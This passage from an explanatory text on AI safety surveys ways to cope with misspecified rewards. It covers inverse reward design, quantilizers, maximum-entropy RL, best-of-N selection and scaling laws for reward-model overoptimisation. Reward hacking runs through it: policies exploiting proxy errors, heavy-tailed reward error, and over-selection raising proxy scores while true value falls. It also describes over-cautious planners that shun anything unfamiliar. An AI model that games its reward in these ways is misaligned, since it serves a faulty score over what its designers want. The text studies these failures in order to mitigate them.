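Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can reach the target by a path of six dirt cells or by a shortcut of four cells, two of them grass. Each step costs 1 point. The robot doesn't know whether a grass cell costs nothing extra or 2 points extra, and gives each a prior probability of 50%. Alice could write a reward that penalises grass, which sends the robot along the path, or one that ignores grass, which sends it over the shortcut. She writes the first. If grass truly costs 2 points, the path scores −6 and the shortcut −8, so with β at 1 the likelihood of her choice is

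e^−6 / (e^−6 + e^−8) = 0.88

If grass truly costs nothing, the shortcut scores −4 and the likelihood is

e^−6 / (e^−6 + e^−4) = 0.12

The posterior probability that grass costs 2 points is therefore 88%.

This result comes entirely from the normalising term. The path has no grass, so it scores −6 under both candidates and the numerators are equal. The robot learns about grass only by comparing what Alice wrote with what else she could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners infer that not all the apples are red, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

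Lava appears on neither route, so its value doesn't affect the numerator or the normalising term of the likelihood. The likelihood is therefore the same whether lava is good or disastrous. Unless the prior links lava's value to that of another terrain, the robot's probabilities for lava's value don't change.

### Approximating the normalising term

In the grass example, Z(w) is a sum of two terms. In general the weights can take any value, so the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many written rewards. The robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find the route it produces, and it needs a separate Z(w) for every candidate true reward.

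Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. In one, they sample a limited number of possible written rewards, plan with each, and sum over them. They found that adding the candidate itself to the sample helped.

The other approximation sums over the possible routes instead of the possible rewards:

Z(w) ≈ (sum over routes ξ of exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave on the training maps under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. The more skilled it assumes the designer to be, the larger β is. When β is 1, the grass example gives the same answer either way, because each written reward produces one of the two routes.

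### Average-case and worst-case planning

As with the delivery robot on the estate, the robot's choice depends on its decision rule as well as the probabilities. Suppose a route over three lava cells saves four points compared with going round, and the robot has three candidate values for lava.

| Value of a lava cell | Probability | Value of three cells | Gain from crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.45 | +3 | 7 |
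| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 4 |
| −5 | 0.10 | −15 | −11 |

An average-case planner calculates the expected gain:

0.45 × 7 + 0.45 × 4 − 0.10 × 11 = 3.85

The average-case planner therefore crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject planning on the average reward because it discards the uncertainty that the inference produced. The average value of a lava cell is −0.05, and a robot certain of that value would act the same way. If the rest of the probability stays evenly split between +1 and 0, the average-case planner goes around the lava only when the probability that a lava cell is worth −5 exceeds one third.

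A worst-case planner chooses the route that does best under its least favourable candidate. Crossing could lose 11 points, so the robot goes round. It would accept any detour with a penalty of less than 15 points, whether the probability of −5 was 10% or 0.1%. In practice, the robot plans for the worst candidate in a sample from the posterior, so it can miss a rare one. Ten draws would miss a candidate with a probability of 10% about 35% of the time, and fifty draws would miss it about 0.5% of the time. Developers who use ensembles of reward models face a similar choice between using the average score and the lowest score.

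The robot can pick the worst candidate once for the whole route, or separately at each step. Picking at each step is more pessimistic, since it can combine one candidate's low value for lava with another's low value for ice. It was also substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this comes from the sampling, because protecting the robot over a whole route requires a single sampled candidate that assigns a low value to every dangerous terrain, whereas step-by-step planning can use a different candidate for each terrain.

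Worst-case planning also depends on what counts as zero. The table measures gains relative to going round. If we measure them relative to crossing instead, going round scores −7, −4 and +11 under the three candidates. Its worst result, −7, is below the zero for crossing, so the planner now crosses, even though its beliefs haven't changed. Minimax regret, the rule used to choose mazes for the mouse, avoids this problem because it compares each option with the best one under the same candidate. The largest regret is 11 for crossing and 7 for going round wherever zero is set, so a planner using this rule goes round in both cases.

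Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead tested three reference points: the robot's starting state, the average feature counts from training, and a measure of all the routes available under each candidate reward. The training average worked best. They attribute this to the test maps being similar to the training maps, so that the robot could usually take a route much like its earlier ones. They expect the best reference point to vary with the situation.

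### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, comparing a robot that followed the written reward literally with robots that inferred a posterior and planned for the worst case.

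In the simplest test, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, but training contained no lava. In another test, it had two sensors that agreed about dirt, grass and targets in training. On the test maps, lava looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other, so a reward that relied on the first sensor would draw the robot into it. Both tests used randomly chosen written rewards. In both, the robots that treated the written reward as evidence entered lava less often than the robot that followed it literally. With two sensors, they also tended to go to the target that both sensors recognised.

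A harder test removed the indicator, so nothing labelled a cell as lava. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the known terrains. The inferring robots again largely avoided lava, because many other linear rewards fitted the known terrains equally well and some penalised lava.

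In the other version, a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward applied to those labels. All the methods did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, and there was a fair chance it would label at least one lava cell as a target. Inference from the written reward is much harder when an earlier component hides what is new, just as a monitor could not rely on the CoinRun agent's internal representation to reveal the coin.

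The designers in all these tests were simulated. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, called the tests toy problems suitable for a proof of concept and wanted to see a realistic test in which a person supplied the reward. The model of the designer is also simple, allowing for random mistakes but not for an engineer who makes the same kind of mistake every time.

### Too much caution, or too little

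A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar misses good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. In the lava example, the worst-case planner goes around the lava even though it assigns 90% probability to candidate reward functions under which crossing gains at least four points. A delivery robot with the same rule might refuse to drive on any new kind of paving.

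The robot's caution depends on the prior, because the written reward carries no information about lava. If the designers' list of candidates went as low as −100, the robot would give up almost 300 points to avoid the lava. If the list went no lower than −1, crossing would gain at least one point under every candidate, and the worst-case planner would drive over the lava. Another NIPS reviewer objected that the paper didn't address the prior at all. A general rule for choosing a prior seems unlikely, so someone still has to decide how bad an unforeseen thing might be.

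The method can also fail when the true reward is not among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. A weighted sum of three colours is unlikely to express what Alice wants. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) tested a similar error by simulating a designer whose true reward depended on combinations of features, then running the inference on the false assumption that each feature counted separately. The robot ended up with little uncertainty but high regret in new environments. Planning for the worst case offers little protection here, because all the remaining candidates may share the same mistake.

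On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that a robot missing relevant features can be "confidently wrong". He described simulations in which a person repeatedly told a robot which of ten actions to take, and the robot could disobey if it inferred that another was better. When the researchers hid enough of the relevant features, the robot could disobey in the first round. Irrelevant extra features did little harm because the robot eventually ruled them out, which is a reason to include too many features rather than too few. In Lavaland, however, the robot can't rule out a feature that never appears in training, so each extra one gives a worst-case planner something else to avoid.

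### Proposing new environments to the designer

A cautious robot still doesn't know the value of lava, but asking Alice might settle it. Mindermann and colleagues have the robot ask the designer to choose a reward from a small set. In their example, Alice would pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights because her assistant never picked one in training. The assistant offers her two rewards, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the second, which shows that overnight flights need a penalty. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five questions led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the small sets were chosen at random. But Alice judges each reward by the behaviour it produces in training, so these questions can't reveal the value of lava if the training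 environment has none. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new environments instead.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, do this. The designer writes a reward for some initial environments, and the system computes a posterior from it. It then searches a simulator for the environment in which the designer's next answer should reduce the uncertainty most:

information = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the answer

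The designer sees how the robot behaves in the new environment and revises the reward, and the cycle repeats. The revised reward can cover all the environments so far or only the new one. The second option follows *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), which combines rewards written separately for each environment.

The lava example shows what this criterion selects. Assume that Alice never makes a mistake, and measure uncertainty as entropy in bits. A map without lava provides no information about lava. On the map where crossing saves four points, her answer separates −5 from the other two values and provides 0.47 bits. On another map, crossing three lava cells scores two points less than going round, before counting the lava itself. Alice would want the robot to cross only if lava were worth +1, so her answer provides 0.99 bits.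 The system proposes this map first, although the other would show immediately whether lava is worth −5. If she wants the robot to go round, the probability of −5 rises to 18%, and her answer on the next map can determine lava's value. The criterion ranks environments by how much they reveal and ignores how harmful the remaining errors are. He and Dragan use it because they can't calculate performance in deployment environments they haven't seen.

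They tested the system on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane motorway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, control effort and distance from other cars. There were about 274,000 possible environments for development and 91,000 for testing. They compared their method with choosing environments at random and choosing them by difficulty, measured by how close the cars and cones were. With simulated designers and six random starting environments, their method inferred rewards with significantly lower regret than either alternative did (p < 0.05). The inferred rewards also did better than the designers' own written rewards.

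In a second experiment, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' institution wrote 36 reward designs over four rounds. No true reward was available, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, speeding and leaving the road. Designs made with the proposed environments had the fewest violations on average. In some of the environments that experts rated as the clearest failures, the car narrowly missed another vehicle but broke none of the rules, so a search for rule violations would have overlooked them. The result is encouraging, but with so few participants, all from one institution, it is weak evidence of how other engineers would do.

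Each proposal took about four minutes, because the system had to plan for 500 candidate rewards in each of 64 environments. The more serious limitation is that the system can propose only environments that the simulator can generate. In these tests, the other cars started within a narrower range of positions than in development, so the test environments were new to the designer but contained nothing that was missing from development. Alice could learn about lava from the system only if somebody had put lava in the simulator. If a proposal then showed her that the reward lacked a feature, she could add the feature, and the system would reinterpret her earlier rewards to include it.

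### Carrying a learned reward to new objects

The robot could also try to work out why people wanted what they showed it, and apply the same reason to objects it has never seen. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) does this for a robot arm that learned its reward from demonstrations. Suppose a person shows the arm how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and it later finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The learned reward covers none of them. Comparing names would match the toothbrush to the paintbrush, and comparing images would match the scrubber, but the person would want the clay because it is also useful in an art class.

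GIFT uses a language model, GPT-4o, to relate new objects to those in the training data. The model first receives the demonstrations and a standard planner's routes in the same scenes, and describes what the person seems to want, such as packing art supplies. It then groups the training objects by what they have in common for that purpose. Finally, it matches each new object to a training object with the same role, or labels it a "distractor". The robot scores plans with its learned reward unchanged, treating the clay, for example, as if it were a paintbrush.

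Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with a pool of more than 50 objects: carrying a mug, sweeping around a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer. They compared it with matching by image, matching by text, and a language model that matched objects without first inferring an intent. They took 250 pairs of routes for each scene and measured how often the reward was higher for the route the person would prefer. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% in the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% in the other two. The language model without an inferred intent often missed relevant objects. On a physical Franka arm, GIFT gave higher rewards for packing the clay and storing a phone with the valuables, and it correctly treated the other new objects as distractors.

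Amin and colleagues also derive a limit on the error that the matching introduces. If K is the similarity between a new state and its match, from 0 to 1, and L is how fast the learned reward can change as similarity falls, then

error ≤ L × sum over steps of (1 − K)

With L at 2 and a similarity of 0.9 at each of ten steps, the error is at most 2 points. However, this error is the matched score's distance from the learned reward's own score for the new objects, not from what the person wants. The formula also assumes that the learned reward already gives similar scores to objects with similar roles. GIFT exists because learned rewards often don't do this, so the limit may not hold where the method is most needed.

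Unlike inverse reward design, GIFT doesn't assign probabilities to a set of possible objectives. It acts on the inferred intent even when the evidence for it is weak, and Amin and colleagues list the lack of calibrated confidence as a limitation. They suggest that a later version could measure its uncertainty and ask the user. The current prompt tells the language model to label an object a distractor if it finds no strong match. If the training scenes contained nothing dangerous, the model could label lava a distractor too, and the robot would treat it as irrelevant, as Alice's written reward did.

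## Randomised policies as protection against a wrong objective

Inverse reward design needs a list of candidate objectives, and it can fail if the true one isn't on the list. A system can also guard against a wrong objective without a list, by choosing at random among its higher-scoring options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If the highest score is a mistake, the system picks that option only some of the time.

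Suppose a system scores two actions at 1.0 and 0.8. A softmax policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(score/temperature). At a temperature of 1, it picks the first action with probability

e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.8) = 0.55

The table shows the average reward if the scores are right and if one action is really worth nothing.

| Policy | Scores are right | First action is worth 0 | Second action is worth 0 |
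|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Softmax, 55% first | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 44% first, 56% second | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The softmax policy loses 0.09 if the scores are right but still gets 0.36 if the first action is worthless. The policy in the last row has the best worst case because it gets the same amount whichever action is bad.

Random choice is useful only when nobody knows how likely the error is. If the designers knew the chance that the first action was worthless, they could do at least as well with a fixed choice, using the first action when the chance was below 20% and the second otherwise. A softmax policy's average lies between those of the two fixed choices, so it can't exceed the better one.

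### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning trains policies to be random in this way. It rewards a policy for its entropy as well as for its results:

objective = expected sum over steps of (reward + α × entropy)

entropy = sum over actions of π(a) · ln(1/π(a))

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and α sets the temperature. For a single decision, the softmax policy maximises this objective. In the example, it has an average reward of 0.910 and an entropy of 0.688, for a total of 1.598. Always taking the first action gives an entropy of 0 and a total of 1.

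Researchers had long suspected that such policies cope well with errors. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that maximising the objective amounts to playing against an adversary who sees the policy and then replaces the reward r with another reward r̃. With α at 1, the adversary may choose any r̃ that satisfies

expected sum over steps of ln(sum over actions of e^(r − r̃)) ≤ ε

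The expectation is over the states the policy visits, and ε is the adversary's budget. Because of the exponential, a large cut to one action's reward uses up the budget quickly.

The argument is easiest to follow for a single decision. The adversary wants the largest average cut that the budget allows. Calculus shows that it should cut each action's reward by ε − ln(1/π(a)), so it cuts most where the policy acts most often. Averaged over the policy's choices, the cut is ε minus the entropy, which gives

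worst-case reward = expected reward + entropy − ε

Since ε is the same for every policy, the policy with the best worst case also maximises reward plus entropy. Eysenbach and Levine prove this by turning the budget into a penalty and dropping the constant.

In the example, an adversary needs a budget of ln(e^1 + e^0), or 1.313, to cut the first action's reward from 1 to 0 and leave the second unchanged. Against that budget, the softmax policy is guaranteed at least 1.598 − 1.313 = 0.285. This is less than the 0.36 in the table because the adversary can do more damage with the same budget by making both actions worth 0.285. If the system always took the first action, an adversary with this budget could push its reward down to almost −0.313.

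### Which errors the entropy bonus covers

Randomising gives weak protection against large errors in the objective. On the housing estate, the delivery robot's score gives the fast policy 6 points and the careful one 4, although the fast policy is actually worth 1. At a temperature of 1, a softmax robot still drives fast 88% of the time and averages about 1.4 points, whereas driving carefully would earn 4. A higher temperature would help here but would also make the robot choose poor actions more often when its scores are right.

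The designer doesn't directly choose which reward errors the policy protects against. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible rewards, there is a reward for which maximum-entropy training gives the policy with the best worst-case performance across that set. But the proof constructs this reward from that policy, so the designer would have to find the policy first.

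Eysenbach and Levine also consider an adversary who changes the effects of actions. For these changes, they prove only a lower bound on the worst-case reward, and training has to use a more pessimistic reward than the one the designer cares about. The pessimistic reward includes the logarithm of the original reward and a term for how unpredictable the next state is. This term can be hard to calculate without a good model of the environment.

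Their experiments show why a varied policy can cope with change. In simulation, they trained a robot arm to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. Standard training had produced one fixed route, which almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy used many routes, and some of them still worked. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. Only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded at 1.5 to 2 cm, and both failed beyond that.

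Adding noise to a finished policy doesn't have the same effect as training a policy to maximise entropy. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy policy acted almost predictably near areas with a large penalty and more randomly once past them. A standard policy with added noise could also get around a new obstacle, but it strayed into the penalised areas.

Eysenbach and Levine tested the effect of changed rewards on four standard control tasks. Both standard and maximum-entropy training did well on the original reward, but only maximum-entropy training did well on the worst reward in the permitted set. Maximum-entropy training maximises the average of that worst reward, r − ln π(a). The test therefore supports the proof, but it isn't evidence that designers' real mistakes fall within the set.

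### Quantilizers

A softmax policy gives every action some probability, including actions that no person would ever take. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which avoids this problem. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser.

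The protection comes from a cap on each action's probability. If γ(a) is the probability of an action under the base, the quantilizer either drops the action or divides its probability by q, apart from a partial share for an action on the boundary. Its probability Q(a) is therefore at most γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the action's harm, which is zero or more and which the score may miss completely. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

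expected harm = sum of Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of γ(a) · c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution. If that is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Suppose all the harm comes from one action that people take once in 100,000 times and that does 100 points of damage. The base's expected harm is then 0.001. If the faulty score ranks this action first, a maximiser takes it every time and does 100 points of damage. The quantilizer takes it once in 1,000 times, so its expected harm is 0.1, which reaches the bound. If harm is unrelated to the score, the quantilizer is no more harmful than the base.

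No other rule can guarantee the same bound and achieve a higher score. Any rule that guarantees the bound must cap the probability of each action a at γ(a)/q, because a higher probability would break the bound if that action were the only harmful one. A quantilizer achieves the highest score possible within this limit by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows until the probabilities add up to 1.

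### When the quantilizer's bound fails to protect

The bound is the base's average harm in the system's current environment, multiplied by 1/q. Suppose a company uses recordings of fast warehouse driving as the delivery robot's base. This driving harms no one in the warehouse, but on the estate it hits a pedestrian on one trip in ten. If each collision counts as 50 points of harm, the base's average harm is 5 points per trip. With q at 0.01, the bound is 500 points, which is no help because a trip can do at most 50 points of harm. Someone therefore has to check the base again each time the system moves to a new environment.

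Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that hidden benefits can also weaken the guarantee. He divides an action's true value into the part in the score and a hidden part. Suppose that half of the base actions have a hidden value of +1 and the other half −1. The base looks harmless because its hidden value averages zero. But if the −1 actions happen to have the higher scores, a quantilizer with q at 0.5 picks only those and averages −1. In general, if the hidden part averages at least −k under the base and never exceeds c, then

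average hidden value ≥ −k/q − (1/q − 1) × c

When c is zero, this is the original bound. When q is 0.01, each point of possible hidden benefit lowers the guarantee by 99 points. If hidden values have no upper or lower limit, only imitating the base has any guarantee.

Quantilizing gives weaker protection when a system makes repeated choices. If the system quantilizes each of three decisions separately with q at 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it quantilizes whole plans instead, a sequence can become at most 10 times as likely, but the system has to score complete plans. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

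Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately faulty scores. A car between two hills was supposed to reach a finish line as quickly as possible, but its score rewarded being far to the right. A hopping robot was supposed to keep moving, but its score rewarded leaning forward. In video pinball, the score left out a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey collected human play for the first two games and took it from an existing dataset for pinball, then trained networks to imitate the games that scored highest on the faulty measures.

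Maximisers earned high faulty scores and low true ones in all three games, and quantilizers did better than maximisers. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee only in pinball, because the hidden part there could only be negative. Imperfect imitation may partly explain the worse results. The pinball data held just 380 games, so a network that imitates the top 10% has 38 games to learn from.

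### Picking the best of many samples

GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a wiki entry last edited in 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but developers already use a similar method with language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The chance that a given answer is picked is at most N times the chance that the model writes it in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap on expected harm as a quantilizer with q at 0.01, which is 100 times the expected harm of a single sample.

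Even with a cap on harm, more selection can make the answers worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: the true reward may rise steadily, rise up to a threshold and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper proposes "hedging", which balances the score against staying close to the original model. It also proposes a variant of best-of-N in which the number of samples is random.

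The same problem occurs in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as the number of candidates, N, grows, selection increasingly favours those whose predicted scores are too optimistic. One remedy is soft best-of-N, which uses a softmax to pick among the candidates so that a single overestimated score doesn't determine the choice.

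Random selection may not be the best remedy, though. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) compares it with a penalty on answers that look unfamiliar, using a small Llama model and up to 512 samples per prompt. The penalty was more stable than softmax selection or a random number of samples, and adding either one to it made little difference to stability. The comparison covers only one model, but it makes sense that a system able to recognise doubtful answers should avoid them instead of choosing them less often.

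It's also hard to tell from ordinary samples how much protection a system needs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that an automated judge's scores can match the true reward on a model's typical answers and still be too high on a few rare ones.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

The KL penalty in RLHF also keeps a policy close to the original model, but more loosely than a quantilizer. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely as it was under the original model. A KL penalty limits only the average logarithm of the ratios between new and original probabilities, so a policy can make a very rare answer millions of times as likely if it still gives that answer only occasionally.

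Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can make the penalty useless. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the score as the true value plus an error, and study how often the error is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so the normal distribution is not heavy-tailed. If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

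Suppose, as an invented example, that an answer from the original model scores above x with probability 1/x³, for any x ≥ 1. A new policy makes very high scores more likely and otherwise behaves as before.

| Scores made more likely | Original probability | New probability | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 100,000 | 1 in a million billion | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |

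In the second row, the policy changes its behaviour less but its score rises just as much, because the rarer answers have higher scores. Using even rarer answers with even higher scores can bring the divergence from the original model arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence must have almost the same true value as the original model, so nearly all of the rise in the score is error.

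Quantilizers still cap harm in this situation, but may stop being useful. Kwa and colleagues also study selection above a score threshold, which is how a quantilizer selects answers, with the threshold rising as q shrinks. They find that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does, the average true value of the selected answers returns to that of the base as the threshold rises, because nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

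These results prove that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed level, since a policy could then keep raising its score by making rare errors more extreme. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can introduce other errors. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid losses beyond the cap.

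Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random text, and the larger one to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. Using the best example 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is a small gain for that much divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and reward models have changed considerably since 2024.

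Light-tailed error is reassuring only if it is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it is in practice. In one of their examples, the score is exactly right for very good and very bad answers but noisy for ordinary ones. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to ordinary answers with large positive errors, so stricter selection doesn't find the very good ones. They suspect this kind of dependence explains why researchers have seen over-optimization even though the reward models they examined appear light-tailed.

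## Reward models pushed beyond their training data

In RLHF, training the policy pushes the reward model beyond its training data. The answers that people compared to train the reward model often came from an early version of the policy. As the policy trains further, it moves towards high-scoring answers that look less and less like those early ones, and nobody has checked the new answers' scores against human judgment. The policy also learns to produce more of whatever the reward model overrates, so the reward model's errors don't average out.

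### A large model in place of people

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need the true value of the language model's answers throughout training, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the true values. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

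They optimised in two ways: by best-of-n sampling, with the proxy picking the answer, and by reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. For best-of-n, the standard formula for the KL divergence from the original model is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. In both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score over the original model with two curves:

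best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

Suppose, with invented values, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/(2β) = 2

At the peak, the KL divergence is 4, or about 147 samples, and the gain is α²/(4β) = 1. With 60,000 samples, d is 3.16 and the gain falls to 0.66. The gain would return to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at ln d = α/β − 1.

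Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 samples, and the curve predicted results well up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to over-optimize them. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

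### Why the gold score turns down

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

expected gold gain = proxy gain × gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance)

When the gold score and the noise have equal variances, half of every rise in the proxy score is noise, but the gold score still rises. It falls only if the relation between the two scores changes as the answers move away from the training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They think this kind of error accounts for most of β, which shrank smoothly as they made the proxy larger.

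More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but training four times on the same ones made none. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no higher than without the penalty. The penalty therefore helped no more than stopping early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

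Their results for one riddle, about what is full of holes but still holds water, show the limits of the set-up.

| Samples | Answer the proxy picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score fluctuates, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions. The gold model also rates the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from a larger model of the same family, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure any difference between the labels and what people actually want.

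### What later work confirmed and changed

Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they still over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length, which is only one of the features a policy can exploit, did not cure the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

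Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of k such draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln k), and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers. If p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the KL divergence, this leads to

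gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

When p is 1, the data limit the gain to 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. The most divergence worth using rises from about 7 to about 13. Any divergence beyond that adds risk without raising the limit on the gain.

Under this theory, the ideal proxy is the best estimate of the true reward that the data allow, and optimising it harder never lowers the expected true reward. Gao and colleagues did measure falls in reward, which suggests that the networks extrapolate badly, a separate problem from having too little data.

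Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 80.3% for √M. The ln M curve did slightly better when the labels were noisy, but √(ln M) was significantly better with the larger proxies and clean labels. The evidence for very slow growth is strong, but the exact form is less certain. The researchers did not train any policies or use human labels. They selected from, or reweighted, 8,192 sampled answers per prompt.

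### Combining several reward models

If more data helps only slowly, developers can instead try to detect where the reward model is unreliable. One method is to train an ensemble, which is several reward models with different random starting points, and lower an answer's score when the models disagree. Suppose three models give one answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all give another answer 0.5. The first answer has the higher average, 0.6, but a large enough penalty for disagreement would rank it below the second.

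| Rule | Disputed answer | Agreed answer | Which one wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.50 | Disputed |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | Agreed |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.54 | 0.50 | Disputed |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.50 | Agreed |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.5²)/3 = 0.127

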